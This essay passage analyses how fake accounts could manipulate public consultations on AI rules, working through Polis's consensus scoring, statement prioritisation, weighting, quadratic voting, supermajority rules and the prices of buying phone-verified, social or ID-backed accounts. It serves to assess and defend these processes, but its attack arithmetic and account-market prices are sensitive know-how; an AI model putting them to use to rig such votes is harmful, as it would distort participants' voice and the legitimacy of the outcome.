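In vTaiwan's consultation on Uber, this method divided 1,238 participants into a group that supported Uber and a group that opposed it. Both groups wanted fair regulation and insurance for drivers. The main axis of the map captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes, and the second captured 6.2 per cent. The map left out more than 70 per cent of the variation, so two people at the same point could still disagree about a lot.

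### Why blocking is cheaper than promoting

As a formula, the group-aware consensus score that Anthropic used is:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over every group *g*

Here P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* who votes on statement *s* will agree with it. The score runs from 0 to 1. In Anthropic's experiment, Huang and colleagues found a median score of 0.70 and a maximum of 0.96, and the cut-off was 0.723.

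Suppose a conversation has groups of 600 and 400 people, and 90 per cent of each group agrees with a statement. The statement's score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the cut-off. An attacker then places 49 accounts in the smaller group, all of which disagree. Agreement in that group falls from 360 out of 400 to 360 out of 449, or 80.2 per cent. The score drops to 0.722, below the cut-off, although about 86 per cent of all accounts still support the statement.

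Now suppose only 40 per cent of the smaller group agrees, so the score is 0.36. To lift the statement over the cut-off, the attacker must raise agreement in that group to 80.3 per cent. This takes 821 false supporters, more than twice the number of real people in the group.

The attacker also can't save effort by putting the false accounts in the larger, friendlier group, because the score would reach only 0.40 even if agreement there rose to 100 per cent. To promote a statement, the false accounts have to pass as members of the group that dislikes it.

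To block a statement, an attacker needs more than *N* × (*S*/*T* − 1) accounts, where *N* is the size of the group the accounts join, *S* is the current score and *T* is the cut-off. The table shows other cases, worked out the same way.

| Aim | Groups and their agreement | Score before | False accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 600 at 90%, 400 at 90% | 0.81 | 49 in the smaller group, or 73 in the larger |
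| Block | 900 at 90%, 100 at 90% | 0.81 | 13 in the smaller group |
| Promote | 600 at 90%, 400 at 40% | 0.36 | 821 in the smaller group |
| Promote | 600 at 90%, 400 at 78% | 0.70 | 48 in the smaller group |

Polis deliberately gives small groups the power to block a statement. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, writes in *Group Informed Consensus* that even one small group united against a statement should be able to stop it from scoring highly. As in Collective Dialogues, anyone who can fake membership of such a group gets the same power.

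Multiplication only partly explains why so few accounts can block a statement. Any high threshold makes blocking easier, because when 80 per cent of a group agrees, one extra "no" lowers that percentage about four times as much as one extra "yes" raises it. If Anthropic had required 85 per cent agreement among all 1,000 participants, 59 false accounts could have blocked the same statement. The group rule makes a much bigger difference when one group is small. With groups of 900 and 100, blocking takes only 13 accounts, while a single threshold for all participants would still require 59.

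The score ignores group size. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups, one of 70 people and one of 30, in which 60 of the 100 people approve of a statement. If 60 per cent of each group approves, the score is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not approve. An attacker therefore has the most effect per account by placing accounts in the smallest group.

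Fake accounts can lower a statement's score by passing on it, because Polis divides the number of agreements by the total number of votes and counts a pass as a vote. Forty-nine accounts that passed on the statement would lower its score exactly as much as 49 that disagreed, and would look less hostile.

### When few people have voted

The example assumes that everyone votes on the statement, that the groups stay the same and that Polis uses raw percentages. In practice, Polis adds 1 to a group's agreements and 2 to its votes, so a statement with no votes starts at one half. This smoothing has little effect in large groups, changing the 49 accounts to 47 and the 821 to 831.

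Partial voting matters more, because statements in Anthropic's experiment received an average of at most about 139 votes each. If the two groups divided those votes 60 to 40, the smaller group would cast about 56, and seven opposing votes would be enough to block a statement at 0.81.

But an attacker can't choose which statement an account votes on, because Polis decides which one to show next. Anthropic's participants voted on an average of 38 of the 275 statements, or roughly one in seven. At that rate, an attacker would need about 50 accounts to produce the seven votes, or could have seven accounts keep voting until the target statement came up. At the typical pace that Gelauff found, voting on all the statements would take about 40 minutes per account.

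A new statement is even easier to manipulate, and in this case promotion also takes only a few accounts. If nobody else has voted on it, five supporters in each of two groups give it a smoothed score of (6/7)² = 0.73, just above Anthropic's cut-off. Honest votes would soon correct this in a busy conversation, but not if the statement appeared an hour before voting closed. A convener can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of votes from each group.

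Anthropic chose its cut-off to reach 95 ideas, so removing one statement could also make room for the next. An attacker whose preferred statement fell just below the cut-off could therefore try to lower the score of a statement just above it. In a group of 400, lowering a score from 0.73 to below 0.723 would take four accounts.

### If the false accounts form their own group

Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive, so false accounts may not stay in the group the attacker intended. If the 49 blockers vote alike, and differently enough from everyone else, Polis may put them in a third group. Agreement in that group would be zero, so the raw score would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, or about 0.02 with smoothing.

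A much smaller number of accounts would be enough if they formed their own group. Ten that all disagreed would reduce the score from 0.81 to about 0.07. But Polis might not give ten accounts a separate group. They would have to stand out along one of the map's two axes, and the resulting division would have to separate participants better than the alternatives. Blockers who fail to blend in may therefore do more damage than those who succeed, or less.

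Accounts promoting a statement can't raise its score if Polis puts them in a separate group. If the 821 supporters form a third group with 100 per cent agreement, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36, the same as before. To raise it, they have to vote on other statements like the group that opposes this one, but 821 newcomers would probably change a group of 400 so much that Polis would redraw the map.

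The number of groups affects the score even if nobody's opinion changes. A statement with 90 per cent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. If the cut-off is fixed at 0.723, false accounts could push the statement below it by splitting the conversation into four groups, even if they all voted for the statement. Ranking the statements, as Anthropic did, offers some protection because extra groups lower other statements' scores too.

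Blair and colleagues object to dividing participants into groups in only one way, because this may miss other important disagreements. In their experiments, Polis's method was also considerably less robust to missing votes than scores that averaged over many divisions.

### How early votes decide what others see

Polis doesn't show every statement equally often. Gelauff reconstructed the rule from the source code:

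priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*V*/5))]²

In this formula, *a* and *p* are the smoothed shares of voters who agreed and passed, *V* is the number of votes so far, and *E* measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the map. The last term raises the priority of new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes. Participants see a statement with a probability proportional to its priority.

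The rule strongly favours statements that get early agreement. If the first ten voters all agree, *a* is 11/12. If they all disagree, *a* is 1/12 and, after squaring, the statement has 1/121 of the priority. After 30 such votes, it has 1/961. Ten early passes lower the priority far more than ten disagreements, because they shrink both *a* and (1 − *p*). For the same value of *E*, a statement with ten passes has about 1/14,600 of the priority of one with ten agreements.

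Ten accounts that reached a new statement first could therefore hide it from most other participants. Its score would then depend largely on their votes, because few honest participants would see it. The bonus for new statements makes this easier, since accounts active when a statement appears have a good chance of seeing it.

Hiding a statement works only if there are more statements than most people vote on. In the more open-ended conversations that Gelauff studied, the median participant voted on 15 per cent of the available statements. In conversations with a small, limited set of statements, the median was 93 per cent, so giving a statement low priority mainly delayed when participants saw it.

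The attack also depends on when the conversation took place. Polis showed statements with equal probability until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. In 2023, when Anthropic ran its experiment, the standard software favoured statements that received early agreement.

Polis also automatically records a statement's author as agreeing with it. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict whether they would have agreed with their own statements. Of 6,980 statements with enough data, 18.5 per cent had authors who would probably have disagreed. These predictions are rough, and one automatic vote rarely matters after dozens of people have voted. It matters more when a statement is new and the first few votes determine who else will see it.

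### How Polis identifies participants

All these attacks require several accounts, which can be very easy to get. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*, the default settings as of July 2020 let people vote anonymously but required them to log in through Facebook or Twitter to submit a statement. Voting therefore had the weaker check, although votes determine the scores. Conveners could change both settings.

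| Setting | How Polis recognises a participant | How one person could still appear twice |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous voting | A cookie in the browser | Open a private window, delete the cookie or change device |
| Social login | A Facebook or Twitter account | Create more social media accounts, within the limits those companies set |
| External identifier | A code passed on by the convener's own website | Get onto the convener's list twice |
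| Single-use link | A link sent to one invited person | Receive links at two addresses |

Polis's maintainers acknowledge that an anonymous voter could vote an unlimited number of times by using private browser windows. They accepted this risk to avoid discouraging people from voting. In August 2026, Gelauff still described the basic version of Polis as designed for easy access rather than for identifying people.

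External identifiers let a convener match each participant to an existing list, such as a polling company's table of ages and genders. The Computational Democracy Project's *xid* says this works only if the convener embeds Polis in its own website. Even then, one person can leave several records. The project's *Configuration Scenarios* recommends sending each member of a closed group a unique link, but says the convener must later merge all records from the same link. For polls with a public link, it suggests social login.

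If each participant needs an identifier or a single-use link, an attacker has to get fake people onto the convener's list. This is much harder than opening a private browser window, if the convener compiled the list carefully.

### Would anyone notice?

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* states that many attacks "would be trivial to detect in the underlying data". It doesn't explain how, because the maintainers fear that details would speed up an arms race. They don't count a large turnout by one camp as gaming, and they consider it valuable.

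The exported records can reveal a crude attack because they show the time of each vote, the participant's number, the statement and the answer. If 49 participants arrived within ten minutes and cast identical votes, anyone who opened the file could see it. Polis would usually not count accounts that voted only on the target statement, because they would fall short of the seven-vote minimum.

A more careful attacker could copy ordinary participants, whose behaviour in Polis is very simple. A typical first session lasts about four minutes, and roughly nine in ten participants in Gelauff's data never returned for a second. One person could give 49 accounts a normal-looking history in a little over three hours. The median conversation stayed open for 11 days, so the attacker could spread them out by adding four or five accounts a day.

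These accounts would need to vote like the smaller group on other statements and disagree or pass only on the target statement. In the example, 40 real members of that group also disagreed or passed on it. If the convener removed every account in the group that had not agreed, they would delete all of the group's opposition, and 40 of the 89 accounts removed would belong to real people.

The closest practical test comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. Like Polis, it looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, but it places users along a line instead of sorting them into groups. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts that built up rating histories typical of different political camps and then all supported the same note. Fewer than ten such ratings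 could lift up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold.

The researchers attacked the core formula without X's other safeguards, and did not manipulate any notes on the live system. Several of them work on Community Notes, and X introduced a new defence as a result of the research. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1 per cent of users for ratings, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

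Selvam and colleagues' results support the maintainers in one respect, because an attacker who reuses accounts becomes easier to find. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way. But a Polis consultation on chatbot rules may happen only once, so the attacker can use each account for a single target and then abandon it. Anonymous Polis voting also requires only a cookie, while Community Notes requires a phone number. One advantage of Polis is that participants can't choose which statement to vote on.

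Suppression may be hard to recognise even when it has a large effect. In simulations cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), coordinated groups making up 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The 49 accounts in the Polis example make up just under 5 per cent of the total. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggests looking for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side, but warns that the algorithm often misjudges which side a note belongs to. A Polis convener would face a similar problem, because the attackers' votes help determine the groups.

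Gelauff removed two of the 271 conversations he had collected because of "vote-integrity concerns", but he does not explain in his paper what caused these concerns. We can't use this to estimate how often people manipulate Polis, because he was studying how conversations work, not searching for attacks, and careful attackers would not have stood out.

A convener that identifies the false accounts may still be unable to work out what the result would have been without them. Polis starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, but the exported data include only the final state. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, he got the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. If a convener deleted 49 accounts and the groups changed, it could not easily tell whether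 the deletion or the missing history caused the change. It could make a fairer comparison by recalculating the groups twice with the same method, once with the suspicious accounts and once without. Outsiders could try this on Anthropic's published data.

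## Can weighting or a different voting rule limit the damage?

A convener that can't tell which participants are fake can still choose how to count the answers. Some popular methods make the problem worse. Weighting a sample to match the population gives extra influence to anyone who claims to belong to a rare group, and quadratic voting, which lets people put several votes on an issue they care about, gives an advantage to people with several accounts. Requiring more than a simple majority works better. If a fifth of the votes are fake, a change that gets more than 60 per cent of the vote must have the support of most genuine voters. But this requirement also makes the company's existing rules harder to change.

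### How weighting can magnify a few fakes

In post-stratification, the convener gives each participant a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of the population but has only 10 members in a sample of 1,000. Each member gets a weight of 5, so the ten count as 50.

Now suppose five fake participants join and claim to belong to the group. The group then has 15 members but still counts for 5 per cent of the weighted result, so the fakes account for a third of that, or about 1.7 per cent. They make up only 0.5 per cent of the sample, so weighting has more than tripled their influence.

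In general, if *f* fakes join *n* genuine members of a group with population share *P*, the fakes hold *P* × *f* / (*f* + *n*) of the total weight. This share cannot exceed *P*, so weighting also limits an attacker who puts every fake in one group. The table continues the example.

| Fakes added to 1,000 genuine participants | Share of the sample | Weighted share if all claim the small group | Weighted share if spread across groups like genuine participants |
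|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 4.9% | 33.3% |

Weighting helps against a large number of fake participants whose creator carelessly gave them similar ages and regions, but not against an attacker who varies these details. It does the most harm when there are only a few fakes and they all claim to belong to the same rare group.

Weighting by opinion is riskier still, because nobody can check the opinions people report. It would have corrected the surplus of AI enthusiasts in Collective Dialogues, but anyone claiming to be worried about AI would then have counted about six times as much as anyone claiming to be enthusiastic.

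### A respondent who counted 30 times

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, a tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times often put Donald Trump ahead when other polls did not. The New York Times reported that one panel member, a 19-year-old Black man from Illinois who supported Trump, sometimes had 30 times the weight of the average respondent. He was a genuine participant. His weight was that large because the pollsters weighted the sample to match the population on small groups, such as young minority voters, and did not cap the weights.

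He alone was enough to lift Trump's support among Black voters into double digits, but his effect on the national result was much smaller. The poll's director, Arie Kapteyn, said that leaving him out would move the estimate by less than one per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) put the effect at "often less than a point" and mentioned another heavily weighted young Black man, who supported Hillary Clinton.

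Weighting by how people said they had voted in 2012 mattered more. When the newspaper removed that weight, the result generally moved by one or two points, and a different candidate led in three of 14 weeks. Some people wrongly say they voted for the winner, so even this adjustment relied on answers the pollsters knew to be unreliable.

In a consultation with 1,000 participants, a weight of 30 would give one person 3 per cent of the result. In the poll, a Clinton supporter happened to partly offset the Trump supporter, but an attacker would have all the fake participants support the same side.

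A convener can trim the weights by setting a maximum. In the earlier example, a maximum of 2 would reduce the five fakes' share from 1.7 to about 1 per cent. It would also reduce the ten genuine members' share from 3.3 to about 2 per cent, although the weighting was meant to give that group its proper say.

*Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) recommends multilevel regression and poststratification instead. This method uses a statistical model of the whole sample to estimate how answers vary with traits such as age, sex and ethnicity, then weights the estimate for each group by its known share of the population. The estimate for young Black men then also draws on answers from other young people and other Black people, so one respondent has much less influence.

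This would reduce the influence of a handful of fakes in a rare group, but the analyst needs a separate model for each question, which would have meant 275 models for Anthropic's experiment. Gelman also warns that the method gives the wrong answer if a sample contains more supporters of one side than its demographic make-up would predict, which a large group of fakes would cause.

### Quadratic voting and split identities

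In an ordinary weighted vote, each person divides a budget of credits among the options, and each credit counts as one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes, so one vote for an option takes one credit, two take four and ten take 100. People can show how strongly they feel, but trying to dominate an issue quickly uses up their credits. Someone with 1,000 credits can cast at most 31 votes on it.

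Splitting the credits among several accounts avoids the rising price of each extra vote. Ten accounts with 100 credits each can buy ten votes each, or 100 in total. Splitting the same 1,000 credits among 1,000 accounts buys 1,000 votes, as many as in an ordinary weighted vote.

If every new account gets its own full budget, a person with ten accounts gets ten times the votes under both quadratic voting and ordinary weighted voting. Quadratic voting has an additional weakness when a person's total credits are fixed, because splitting them across accounts still increases that person's votes, while in an ordinary weighted vote the total stays the same.

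In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues report testing two voting rules with 183 people, well short of OpenAI's minimum. The participants were blind people in the United States and people in the Global South. They voted on how an image generator should handle the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which tends to produce a female nurse and a male CEO. The system randomly assigned them to quadratic or weighted voting, and to either equal budgets of voting tokens or a distribution in which a fifth of the participants held 80 per cent of the tokens.

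Suppose 100 people share 10,000 tokens unequally. Twenty of them have 400 tokens each and the other 80 have 25 each. In a weighted vote, the 20 rich participants control 80 per cent of the votes. In a quadratic vote, each of them can buy 20 votes for an option while everyone else can buy five, so the rich participants have 400 of the 800 votes, or half. But if each rich participant could split their 400 tokens evenly across 16 accounts, they would have 80 votes each and 1,600 of the 2,000 votes together, which is 80 per cent again.

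*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports 177 participants. It found that people who used quadratic voting rated the process about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale. Those with equal budgets were also much less worried that the distribution of votes could produce an unexpected outcome. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI said that people saw methods as fairer if they captured strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. It did not mention that participants had rated quadratic voting slightly lower for participatory democracy and civil liberties.

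The experiment measured how fair the process felt, not whether it could withstand an attack. People signed up by email, and the system issued tokens to each account. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that fake accounts could interfere, and leave identity checks to future work. They also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but none of their four conditions used one person, one vote.

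People can get round the rising price without fake accounts. Someone who already has ten votes on an issue must pay 21 credits for the next one, while someone with none pays one credit, so persuading or paying others to vote is cheaper than buying more votes oneself. The team's grant report acknowledges that such vote trading is very hard to suppress. An organised group gets the same benefit if its members agree to put their credits on the same issue.

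### Rules that make extra accounts useless

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under additional names. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues have studied such rules. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) describes the research in this area as mainly a series of impossibility results.

Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that option A wins when *a* people vote for it and *b* people vote for option B. If A already has at least one supporter, that person must not gain by voting again, so *p*(*a* + 1, *b*) cannot be higher than *p*(*a*, *b*). A sensible rule also must not make people worse off for voting, so *p*(*a* + 1, *b*) cannot be lower either. So once A has one supporter, more supporters do not change its probability of winning, and the same is true for B.

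A vote of 999 to 1 must therefore give each option the same chance of winning as a vote of 1 to 1. If the rule treats both options alike, the result has to be a coin toss. If the rule favours existing policy, it can keep that policy unless everyone wants to change it, which gives every participant a veto over change. Neither rule would be much use for deciding what a chatbot should do, since almost any proposal will have at least one opponent.

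### How large a majority is enough?

In 2019, Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon set a more modest goal. They accepted that fake voters would influence the vote, but wanted to prevent them from forcing through a change that most honest voters opposed. They proposed requiring a supermajority for any change from the status quo.

Let σ be the share of votes that are fake, so honest voters cast 1 − σ. In the worst case, every fake supports the change. If the change receives a share *v* of all votes, at least *v* − σ must come from honest voters. For this to be more than half of the honest votes:

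*v* − σ > (1 − σ)/2, and therefore *v* > (1 + σ)/2

If a fifth of 1,000 votes may be fake, a change needs more than 600 votes to pass. The convener can get the same result by adding 200 imaginary votes for the status quo and then using a simple majority. Meir and colleagues extend this method to decisions with more than two options.

Honest voters must also be able to bring about a change. If all the fakes oppose it, the most it can receive is 1 − σ, so:

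1 − σ > (1 + σ)/2, and therefore σ < 1/3

If a third or more of the votes are fake, no supermajority can meet both conditions. Even well below a third, fake votes can make change very difficult.

| Share of votes that are fake | Votes needed for a change | Honest support needed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 52.5% | Over 55% |
| 10% | Over 55% | Over 61% |
| 20% | Over 60% | Over 75% |
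| 30% | Over 65% | Over 93% |

The convener must estimate σ before choosing the threshold, and a low estimate weakens the protection. If the convener allows for 5 per cent fakes but the true figure is 15 per cent, a change could pass with the support of only 44 per cent of honest voters. Meir and colleagues suggest estimating the share of fakes by sampling, but that share can change within a week, as it did in the podiatry survey.

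The formula also gives the share of fakes that a published result could withstand. If a proposal wins a vote share *v*, most honest participants must have supported it as long as σ is below 2*v* − 1. The Collective Dialogues policies won at least 75 per cent, so most honest participants must have supported them unless half or more of the votes were fake. In Taiwan's assembly, 55.6 per cent wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms, a result that could withstand fakes making up about 11 per cent of the weighted total. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the honest participants, who may not be typical of the public.

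Low turnout makes it much harder to guarantee anything about the wider public. Meir and colleagues use μ for the share of people who don't vote, and count both μ and σ as shares of everyone, including the fakes. They prove that if nothing is known about the non-voters' opinions, a voting rule can meet both conditions only when 3σ + 2μ < 1. Even without any fakes, more than half of those eligible must therefore vote, because the non-voters might all have been on the other side. In a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

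The condition is easier to meet if the voters are a random sample of those eligible. It becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fewer than a third of the votes cast are fake, whatever the turnout. A supermajority rule therefore works much better when participants are chosen by lottery than when anyone can join, provided the people who accept the invitation resemble those who ignore it. In Taiwan's assembly, the two groups differed at least in education.

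### Who chose the status quo?

Any supermajority rule needs a fallback for when a proposal fails. For an amendment to OpenAI's Model Spec, the fallback would be the existing text. The fallback is less clear when someone is writing an AI's first set of principles.

In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) consider a country writing a constitution after a dictatorship. They argue that voters must be able to choose "no constitution", even if the ballot lists several drafts, and that the drafters should try again if this option wins. Without that option, the people who set up the vote can "veto the status quo" by deciding on their own that there must be a change.

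If an AI model has no written principles, its training data and the people who rate its answers still determine how it behaves. Often the developer also has its own written principles. Anthropic did in 2023, but participants in its experiment voted on separate statements and could not choose to keep the company's principles as a whole. The Inclusive.AI ballot included an option to leave the current model unchanged, and participants gave it between 5 and 16 per cent of their tokens on average, depending on the group and voting method.

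When a change needs more than a simple majority, the chatbot's current behaviour can decide the result. Suppose 55 per cent of participants want a chatbot to give detailed medical advice, 45 per cent want it to refuse, and any change needs 60 per cent. If the chatbot currently refuses, a proposal to allow the advice fails. If it currently gives the advice, a proposal to make it refuse also fails. Either way, the chatbot keeps doing what the developer chose, and raising the threshold to guard against fake participants makes this more likely.

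A convener could reduce the developer's advantage by requiring only a simple majority to adopt the first text and a supermajority to change it later. But a few fake participants could then decide a close vote on the first text, so the convener would need to be much more certain that each participant was a separate person.

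## Can identity checks ensure that each person is counted once?

No identity check now available can guarantee that each person is counted once, but a good one makes false participants far more expensive. Confirming a false account with a US phone number cost 26 cents on average in the year to July 2025, so an attacker could have outnumbered 1,000 honest participants for about $260. The same number of accounts verified by iris scan would have cost about $30,000 at the lowest black-market price journalists found in 2023. Even a perfect check can't stop people from selling their accounts, letting a chatbot answer for them or voting as a campaign tells them to.

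Proof of personhood is any method that shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system. Email addresses and phone numbers are weak substitutes because one person can easily have several.

### Email, social login and phone numbers

An email check sends a link or code to the address a participant gives. Anyone who owns a web domain can create as many addresses on it as they like. A convener could accept only addresses from a large provider such as Gmail, but people can buy those. *SecuritySnack*, a review of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, lists a Chinese-language shop offering Gmail accounts from about $1.37.

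Social login, which Polis conveners can require, relies on a company such as Facebook or X to keep out false accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, compared account prices on three markets. An X account cost 1.3 euro cents and a Facebook account cost 8.6 cents. The team also wrote software that automatically opened accounts on X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts immediately.

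The platforms remove fake accounts, but often too late to protect a short consultation. The researchers bought likes, comments and followers, and five weeks later checked the accounts that had supplied them. X had removed 82 per cent of these accounts, Facebook 39 per cent and TikTok 4 per cent. The median Polis conversation that Gelauff studied was open for 11 days. An account used only to log in to a consultation also gives the platform less activity to notice than one that posts paid comments.

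A phone check texts a code to the participant and accepts each number once. Sellers get round it by keeping thousands of SIM cards and charging customers to receive a single code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the daily price of this service in 197 countries. The average phone number prices below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The column for 49 accounts refers to the earlier example of blocking a popular Polis statement.

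| What the convener requires | Price of one | 1,001 accounts, to outnumber 1,000 people | 49 accounts, to block a statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X login | €0.013 | €13 | €0.64 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| Facebook login | €0.086 | €86 | €4.21 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| UK phone number | $0.10 | $100 | $4.90 | University of Cambridge |
| US phone number | $0.26 | $260 | $12.74 | University of Cambridge |
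| Australian phone number | $3.24 | $3,243 | $159 | University of Cambridge |
| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $4,935 | $242 | University of Cambridge |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with phone numbers from one large seller and over 90 per cent with numbers from another. If the first seller charged for every attempt, 1,001 working accounts would cost about $1,240 instead of $260. Virtual numbers caused much of the difference, because they often carry data showing that they belong to a bulk provider. A convener can force an attacker to pay for physical SIM cards by refusing these numbers.

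The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Organisers of a national consultation can require a domestic number, but even at the Japanese price, outnumbering 1,000 people would cost about half as much as one run of Collective Dialogues.

Phone checks exclude people without their own phone, including those who share one with their family. They also give the convener a number that may be traceable to the participant's name, while a social login can reveal the participant's profile.

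### Government identity documents

In an online document check, people usually submit a photo of their identity card or passport and a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The convener can then refuse a second account with the same name and date of birth, so an attacker needs other people's documents. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that criminals can buy a scan of an ID with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal. If each set cost $15, 1,001 would cost about $15,000. Criminals can also feed false video to systems that require a live picture.

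Checking a document's details with the authority that issued it helps, but is not always enough. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that a paid service for verifying US driving licences does not compare the photograph with the one on record. Someone with the details of a real licence could therefore use them with a different photograph.

Ford (2020) argues in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that nothing in one set of identity papers proves that the holder has no other set. Officials issue documents after looking at earlier documents, so a forged birth certificate or one bribed clerk can be enough to create a second official identity. Creating 1,001 false identities this way would be difficult, but a criminal organisation or a spy agency might manage a few dozen.

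About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. Refugees, stateless people and homeless people are especially likely to lack one. To pass a document check, everyone else has to give their legal name, date of birth and photograph to the convener or a company it hires. In Anthropic's experiment, this check would have created a list of 1,002 names. If the list leaked, someone could link the names to the participants' opinions.

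### Pseudonym parties

Ford's alternative relies on the fact that a person can only be in one place at a time. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, when the organisers close the entrances. Attendees then leave one by one, and each has one digital token scanned on the way out. The organisers publish the list of tokens, and anyone who was there can compare its length with the size of the crowd. The tokens work for online votes until the next party. Parties in different cities must close their doors at the same moment, so nobody can attend two.

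A second token therefore requires a second person. Organisers could still use fake video to invent attendees or a whole event. Ford suggests secretly choosing volunteers from other cities by lot to attend and report what they saw.

Ford also considers an attacker who hires people to attend, collect one genuine token each and vote as instructed. Every token belongs to a real person, so counting attendees would not reveal the attack. He doubts that anyone could detect such deals without intrusive surveillance, so he tries to make them worthless to the buyer. Each attendee leaves their phone at a desk and enters a curtained booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fake ones, which can be used to vote but aren't counted. The real token is printed first, and only the attendee knows which one that was. They can sell a fake token and use the real one to vote as they like, and they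 never have to prove which is which.

This works best for people who care about the result. A hired attendee with no opinion on chatbot rules has little reason to cheat the buyer and may hand over the real token. The design was also unfinished when Ford described it.

Ford compares methods on four goals. A method should be inclusive (nearly everyone can take part), equal (each person gets one vote), secure (against fakes and misuse) and private (which includes freedom from bribery and coercion).

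| Method | Inclusive | Equal | Secure | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Biometrics, such as iris scans | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Vouching by acquaintances | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Pseudonym parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He rejects vouching because friends can confirm that someone plays the piano, but not that the person has no second account. Asking friends to vouch for this would also discourage people from keeping parts of their lives separate.

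Ford helped to invent pseudonym parties, so his perfect score for them deserves some caution. He acknowledges that the comparison is informal, and "yes" means only that he thinks a well-designed version could meet the goal. The "yes" for inclusion is the least convincing. Prisoners, people with limited mobility and people who must work at the appointed time can't attend. Ford proposes varying the dates and letting absent workers use location tracking to prove where they were, which would reduce their privacy somewhat. People willing to travel to an event to vote on a chatbot's rules would also be an unusual group.

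### Iris scans

The best-known biometric system is World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) describes its scanner, the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. Software turns the iris images into a code and checks whether it matches an earlier one. According to a Biometric Update account of a company talk, the system splits the codes into pieces held on different computers. A new user receives a credential that can prove its holder is one of the registered people without revealing which one.

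Checking for duplicates is much harder than unlocking a phone, because the system must compare each newcomer with everyone already registered. Ford gives an error rate of one false match in 100,000 comparisons for a good iris scanner. At that rate, a newcomer would falsely match about 180 people in a register of 18 million. If the system required both irises to match and the errors were independent, the rate would fall to one in 10 billion, and a newcomer would have a 0.2 per cent chance of any false match. But a cheat would then need to disguise only one eye to register twice. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on World's system.

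People can avoid the scanner by buying someone else's credential. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported that credentials were on sale for as little as $30, and the project acknowledged the problem. World has since added a check that compares a live selfie with the Orb's picture of the user's face. In its product for Zoom calls, one check normally lasts 24 hours, but an employer can extend this to 30 days. A convener could ask for a new selfie at every session, which would make a bought credential much harder to use.

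The chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, World's parent company, put the number of people scanned at 18 million, Biometric Update reported in 2026. That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, so a global consultation that required World ID would exclude nearly everyone. Others would have to reach an Orb to be scanned, and in some places regulators have intervened. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data collected there, and the Philippine privacy commission ordered the project to stop, in both cases because cryptocurrency payments had undermined people's consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

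The convener would learn very little about each participant, but would have to trust World. Adler and colleagues warn that the issuer of a credential may know of weaknesses that let it create false credentials for its own use. If OpenAI required World ID, it would rely on a company co-founded by its own chief executive to decide who counted as a person.

### Personhood credentials

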